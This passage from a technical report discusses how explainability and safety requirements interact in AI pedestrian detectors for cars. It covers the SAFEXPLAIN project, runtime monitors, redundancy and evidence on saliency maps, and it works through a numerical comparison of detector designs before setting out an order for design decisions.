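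The SAFEXPLAIN project's *AI-FSM* (2024) is a functional safety management (FSM) annex that a company applies together with its existing process. It adds the phases that AI needs to the V-model. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project up to March 2024, lists these as setting up training and validation data, training the network, and using the trained network in operation. AMLAS covers much of the same material. An annex is practical because a company keeps its procedures for brakes, wiring and ordinary code.

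This process includes explanation methods from the beginning. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls this "explainability by design" and contrasts it with the lack of any systematic way to build such methods into safety-critical AI development. This would mean deciding before training which internal values the detector should expose, instead of looking for them after a failure.

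The project also developed checks for whether an output can be trusted. According to CORDIS, these can identify three situations: the input differs from the training data, as when a network trained only on people is given an image of a dog; the network is unreliable even on familiar input; or the image contains too little information, for example because objects overlap.

A monitor that distinguishes between an unfamiliar object, an unreliable network and overlapping objects serves both requirements with the same signal. The car can slow down in all three situations, and the engineer learns where to start fixing the problem. An unfamiliar object calls for more varied training data, and an unreliable network calls for retraining. Overlapping objects may call for a second sensor, because more training cannot restore what the camera did not record. The explanation is still limited, because an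 engineer who learns that the network was unreliable on a familiar image does not yet know that the strips on someone's trousers were the cause.

### How much depends on the network

SAFEXPLAIN's architecture patterns differ in how much influence the learned component has. CORDIS distinguishes three levels. The examples in this table apply them to emergency braking:

| Role of the network | Example | If the network misses a pedestrian |
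|---|---|---|
| It adds safety-related information | The network marks people on a display, while a radar and fixed rules control the brakes | The radar and rules work as before |
| It intervenes in safety management | The car can brake because of the network's report or the radar's | The radar has to detect the person |
| It implements the safety function | Only the network's report triggers braking | The car fails to brake unless a monitor or another network reacts |

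The detector in the running example is at the third level, where it needs the strongest evidence. Moving it to the second level might reduce the risk more than any explanation of its errors would. But the radar would be a second source of needless stops.

SAFEXPLAIN's small Core Demo shows how AI can influence a decision without determining it alone. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) names assisted braking as the intended automotive use. The demo consists of replaceable blocks that run the network, supervise it and diagnose faults.

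For the most critical uses, BSC's *Software-only smart AI diverse redundancy* describes running AI models several times with deliberate differences between the runs, so that a single hardware fault or wrong output is less likely to cause a failure. Repeating the same calculation on the same image would reveal some hardware faults, but a network that missed a child would miss the child again. The runs therefore have to differ in a way that affects the output. For example, a car could run the detector on the original image and a mirrored copy.

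### The demonstration in a simulator

The automotive case study covered detecting road users, estimating their distance, predicting their paths and avoiding collisions. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes the resulting system, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator. A perception node detects lanes and objects. A decision node combines the information using fixed rules, decides whether to brake and issues collision warnings. A controller operates the simulated car. A supervision node checks for poor perception and anomalies, and an overlay node displays detections, warnings and the state of the system. Underlying software starts these parts and monitors them for faults.

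Suppose a simulated man steps onto the road. If the perception node detects him, an engineer can follow everything after that, because the braking logic consists of rules and the display shows the detection that led to the stop. If the node misses him, the display shows an empty road. The supervision node may raise a warning, but the engineer cannot learn from the rules or the display why the man was missed, because the design does not make the learned detector itself readable.

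The description published with the demonstration gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or reaction time, so an engineer cannot judge whether supervision made the simulated car safer. The project's released software includes space, rail and car cases, which SAFEXPLAIN (2025) describes as "toy" examples.

AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*, an account by the partner responsible for the spacecraft case, gives slightly more detail. It reports a live demonstration of a simulated approach to a satellite, in which the team added sensor noise, delayed images and deliberately disturbed the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, but AIKO doesn't say how many there were. If there were ten, the result would show, with the same 95% confidence as before, only that the system misses no more than 26% of such anomalies. The team also chose the disturbances itself, which makes them easier to anticipate than those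 that occur in space or on a road.

Manufacturers may get more direct use from exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), a public list for automotive, rail and aerospace cases. If engineers learn from an explanation that their detector fails for people wearing reflective strips, they could add that condition to such a catalogue, and others could test for it without producing the explanation again.

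Another European project, AITHENA, tests the two requirements in separate scenarios. In one scenario from its *Testing and evaluation methodology for AI driven CCAM systems* (2024), a car explains braking that seems odd because the vehicle causing it is hidden from view. The next scenario tests how robustly the planning software handles unknown situations. Combining the two would show whether the explanation remains correct in an unfamiliar situation, when a supervising driver most needs it.

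### Where understanding makes the car safer

Explanations can help engineers find a flaw, which they can then test for and repair. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used saliency maps to identify spurious detections by a network that detects bus chargers. The researchers then used the maps to create more training data, which made the network more robust. Engineers could address the pedestrian detector's possible reliance on crosswalks in the same way.

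Explanations helped people identify a driving model's bias in an experiment with *OCTET*, a method that produces counterfactual images for such models (Criteo AI Lab, 2025). None of the 20 people without explanations identified the bias, compared with 65% of the 20 who saw counterfactual images. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 experiments. People who saw the explanations also correctly predicted the model's decisions on new images 70% of the time, compared with 52% in the control group.

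This is good evidence that realistic edited images can expose a flaw, but it is not evidence about saliency maps, which the experiment did not test. Seven of the 20 people who looked at the explanations still missed the bias, so a manufacturer should have several engineers examine the same images separately. If three engineers each had an independent 65% chance of finding a flaw, all three would miss it about 4% of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

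Concepts named in human terms can also support a monitor, as in the SafeX example. If a pedestrian check is based on heads and posture, engineers can predict some of its mistakes before a test, such as the one involving the round sign. So far, this argument rests mainly on the design.

Robust training may improve both a network's behaviour and its explanations. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand small adversarial changes. The gradient maps of these classifiers followed shapes that people recognise, while those of ordinary classifiers looked mostly like noise.

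A detector that simply adds up weighted pixel values shows one way this can happen. The gradient for each pixel is its weight. Suppose 100 background pixels each have a weight of 0.01 and are 0.05 brighter, on average, when a pedestrian is present. Together they raise the score by

100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05.

If every pixel may change by up to 0.1, an attacker can use the same pixels to lower the score by

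100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Some pixels harm a detector's performance under attack more than they help it. Robust training tends to reduce the weights on these pixels towards zero, so they disappear from the gradient map.

Later work supports the effect for classifiers. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) also reports it for randomized smoothing, so it does not depend on one training method. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested more than the appearance of the maps. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels from images and retrained classifiers on what was left. The pixels ranked highest by robust classifiers' gradients carried more of the useful information, but those ranked highest by ordinary classifiers' gradients often did not.

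It is less clear how much of this a pedestrian detector would gain. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences for detectors lag behind those for classifiers, and that inconsistent evaluations make them hard to compare. Robust training can also reduce accuracy, as the certified networks described earlier show. A robust detector may still depend on the crosswalk, because small pixel changes cannot remove a crosswalk from the image. In that case, a clearer map would help the engineer notice this dependence, but the training would not have fixed it.

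### Where the two requirements compete

Explanations take computing time. Florez-Zela's D-RISE setup runs the detector 2,000 times to produce one saliency map. If each run takes 20 milliseconds, the map takes 40 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 556 metres. Even a short written reason added 142 milliseconds in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

Engineers can avoid most of this conflict by producing explanations from recordings after the drive. But a monitor that has to react to each image must run during the drive. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that such a monitor should not take too long or use up the resources of the system it checks.

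Redundancy can make the whole system harder to understand. Suppose a car brakes if at least two of three networks detect a pedestrian. One network responds mainly to legs, another to heads, and the third to crosswalks. When a parked car hides someone's legs, the first network detects nothing, so the car brakes only if the other two both detect a pedestrian. Whether the car brakes for a half-hidden person therefore depends on a crosswalk. An engineer who examined the networks one at a time could easily miss this.

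The number of cases also grows quickly. Three networks that each report whether a person is present can produce eight combinations of outputs. If each network has a monitor that can raise an alarm, there are 64 combinations, and over three successive images there are 262,144. More cases could make a failure harder to trace, but this is an argument, not a measured effect. A test could give engineers the same recorded failure in a car with one network and a car with three, and time how long they take to find the cause. The extra networks might help, because a disagreement between them points to the image in which something went wrong.

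Researchers disagree about whether readability reduces accuracy, and the evidence for images is limited. Kuznietsov and colleagues accept readable functions in SafeX only if they meet the performance requirements. This condition seems right, because a clear explanation of why a car failed to brake does not protect a pedestrian.

A convincing explanation may also lead engineers to test less. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) used interviews and a survey of data scientists, and found that they trusted interpretability tools too much and that few could describe the tools' output accurately. This overtrust is similar to the over-reliance found in drivers. The study does not show that the data scientists ran fewer tests as a result, so the effect on testing remains an inference.

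Suppose a team planned 600 encounters without a failure, but stops after 300 because all the saliency maps highlight people. The tests then support a failure rate below one in 100 instead of one in 200, and the maps cannot replace the missing encounters. A team can avoid this by fixing the number of encounters before anyone sees a map.

### Choosing between two detectors

Suppose a manufacturer has an opaque detector that misses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000 and a readable one that misses two. Each has its own monitor. The opaque detector's monitor catches half of its misses. The readable detector's monitor catches 90%, because it can compare the concept scores with the final output. The numbers are invented, and the residual rates follow from *p*(1 − *c*) as before:

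| Design | Misses per 10,000 encounters | Share the monitor catches | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque detector with its own monitor | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Readable detector with its own monitor | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Opaque detector with a concept monitor | 10 | 80% | 2 |

The readable detector is worse than the opaque one on its own but better with its monitor. If that monitor catches only 75% of its misses, 20 × 0.25 = 5 go uncaught and the advantage disappears. Below 75%, the opaque design is safer. The third row shows the kind of combination SafeX proposes, in which a separate concept network monitors the opaque detector. If the network catches more than 80% of the opaque detector's misses, that detector becomes the best choice again. A manufacturer that compares only the first two designs may therefore give up accuracy in the detector for readability that the monitor could have provided.

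All three designs meet the running example's limit of one failure in 200 encounters, which is 50 in 10,000. Both detectors would meet it even without a monitor, so the manufacturer also has to compare false alarms to choose between the designs. Measurements by Yatbaz and colleagues showed that a monitor can catch more misses simply by raising more false alarms. The comparison is unfair if the readable design reaches 90% only in this way, so both monitors should run at the same false-alarm rate.

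The monitor may also delay braking. If the readable design needs an extra 50 milliseconds, the car's stopping distance from 50 km/h increases from 19 to 19.7 metres. The design still meets the requirement for people who come into view 25 metres ahead, because the total distance needed is 24.4 metres: 19.7 for stopping, 4.2 for three missed images and 0.5 for the permitted distance error.

Someone who comes into view only 19 metres ahead is outside that requirement but still matters. The car with the opaque detector just stops in time, while the slower, readable design hits the person at about 12 km/h. If more than three encounters in 10,000 began between 19 and 19.7 metres, the readable design would hit more people in total than the opaque one. These impacts would be much less severe than hitting a person the car has missed altogether, which may happen at 50 km/h. An impact at 12 km/h has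 about 6% of the energy of one at that speed.

Testers would need a great deal of data to confirm any of this. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 independent encounters with each detector. To show that the readable detector's monitor catches more than 75% of its misses, they would need at least 11 misses, all caught. That many misses would occur in about 5,500 encounters. A monitor that catches 90% of misses would pass this test only 31% of the time, so the team should plan a longer one.

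If tests show no clear difference between the designs, the readable one is preferable, provided that its delay and false alarms are acceptable. Engineers can find the cause of any remaining missed detection sooner and may be able to fix it. But they should not count possible future fixes when assessing the car's current safety.

### The order of decisions

An engineer can avoid some of these conflicts by making the decisions in this order:

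1. Set limits for the whole car on missed pedestrians, needless stops and reaction time. Without these, nobody can tell whether an extra 50 milliseconds is affordable.
2. Decide how much braking depends on the network. If a radar and fixed rules can meet the limits, the network may only need to add information. If braking depends on the network alone, plan for independent checks and much more testing.
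3. List who needs an explanation, for what purpose and when. Produce the engineer's saliency maps after the drive. Put only explanations that a driver or monitor can act on into the car.
4. Train a readable and an opaque detector on the same data. Try a readable monitor on the opaque one as well, so that the choice includes all three designs.
5. Compare complete designs at the same false-alarm rate, measuring each monitor on the misses of the detector it will accompany. Rule out any design that breaks the limits, however readable it is. Among those the tests cannot separate, prefer the one whose failures engineers can trace.
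6. Fix the number of test encounters before examining any explanations. Let the explanations add tests, but never remove them.
7. Choose what the car will record, including the raw images and the software version, and check that engineers can replay a staged failure from the recording. Then run the final tests on the complete system, with recording and monitoring switched on, because both can affect its timing.
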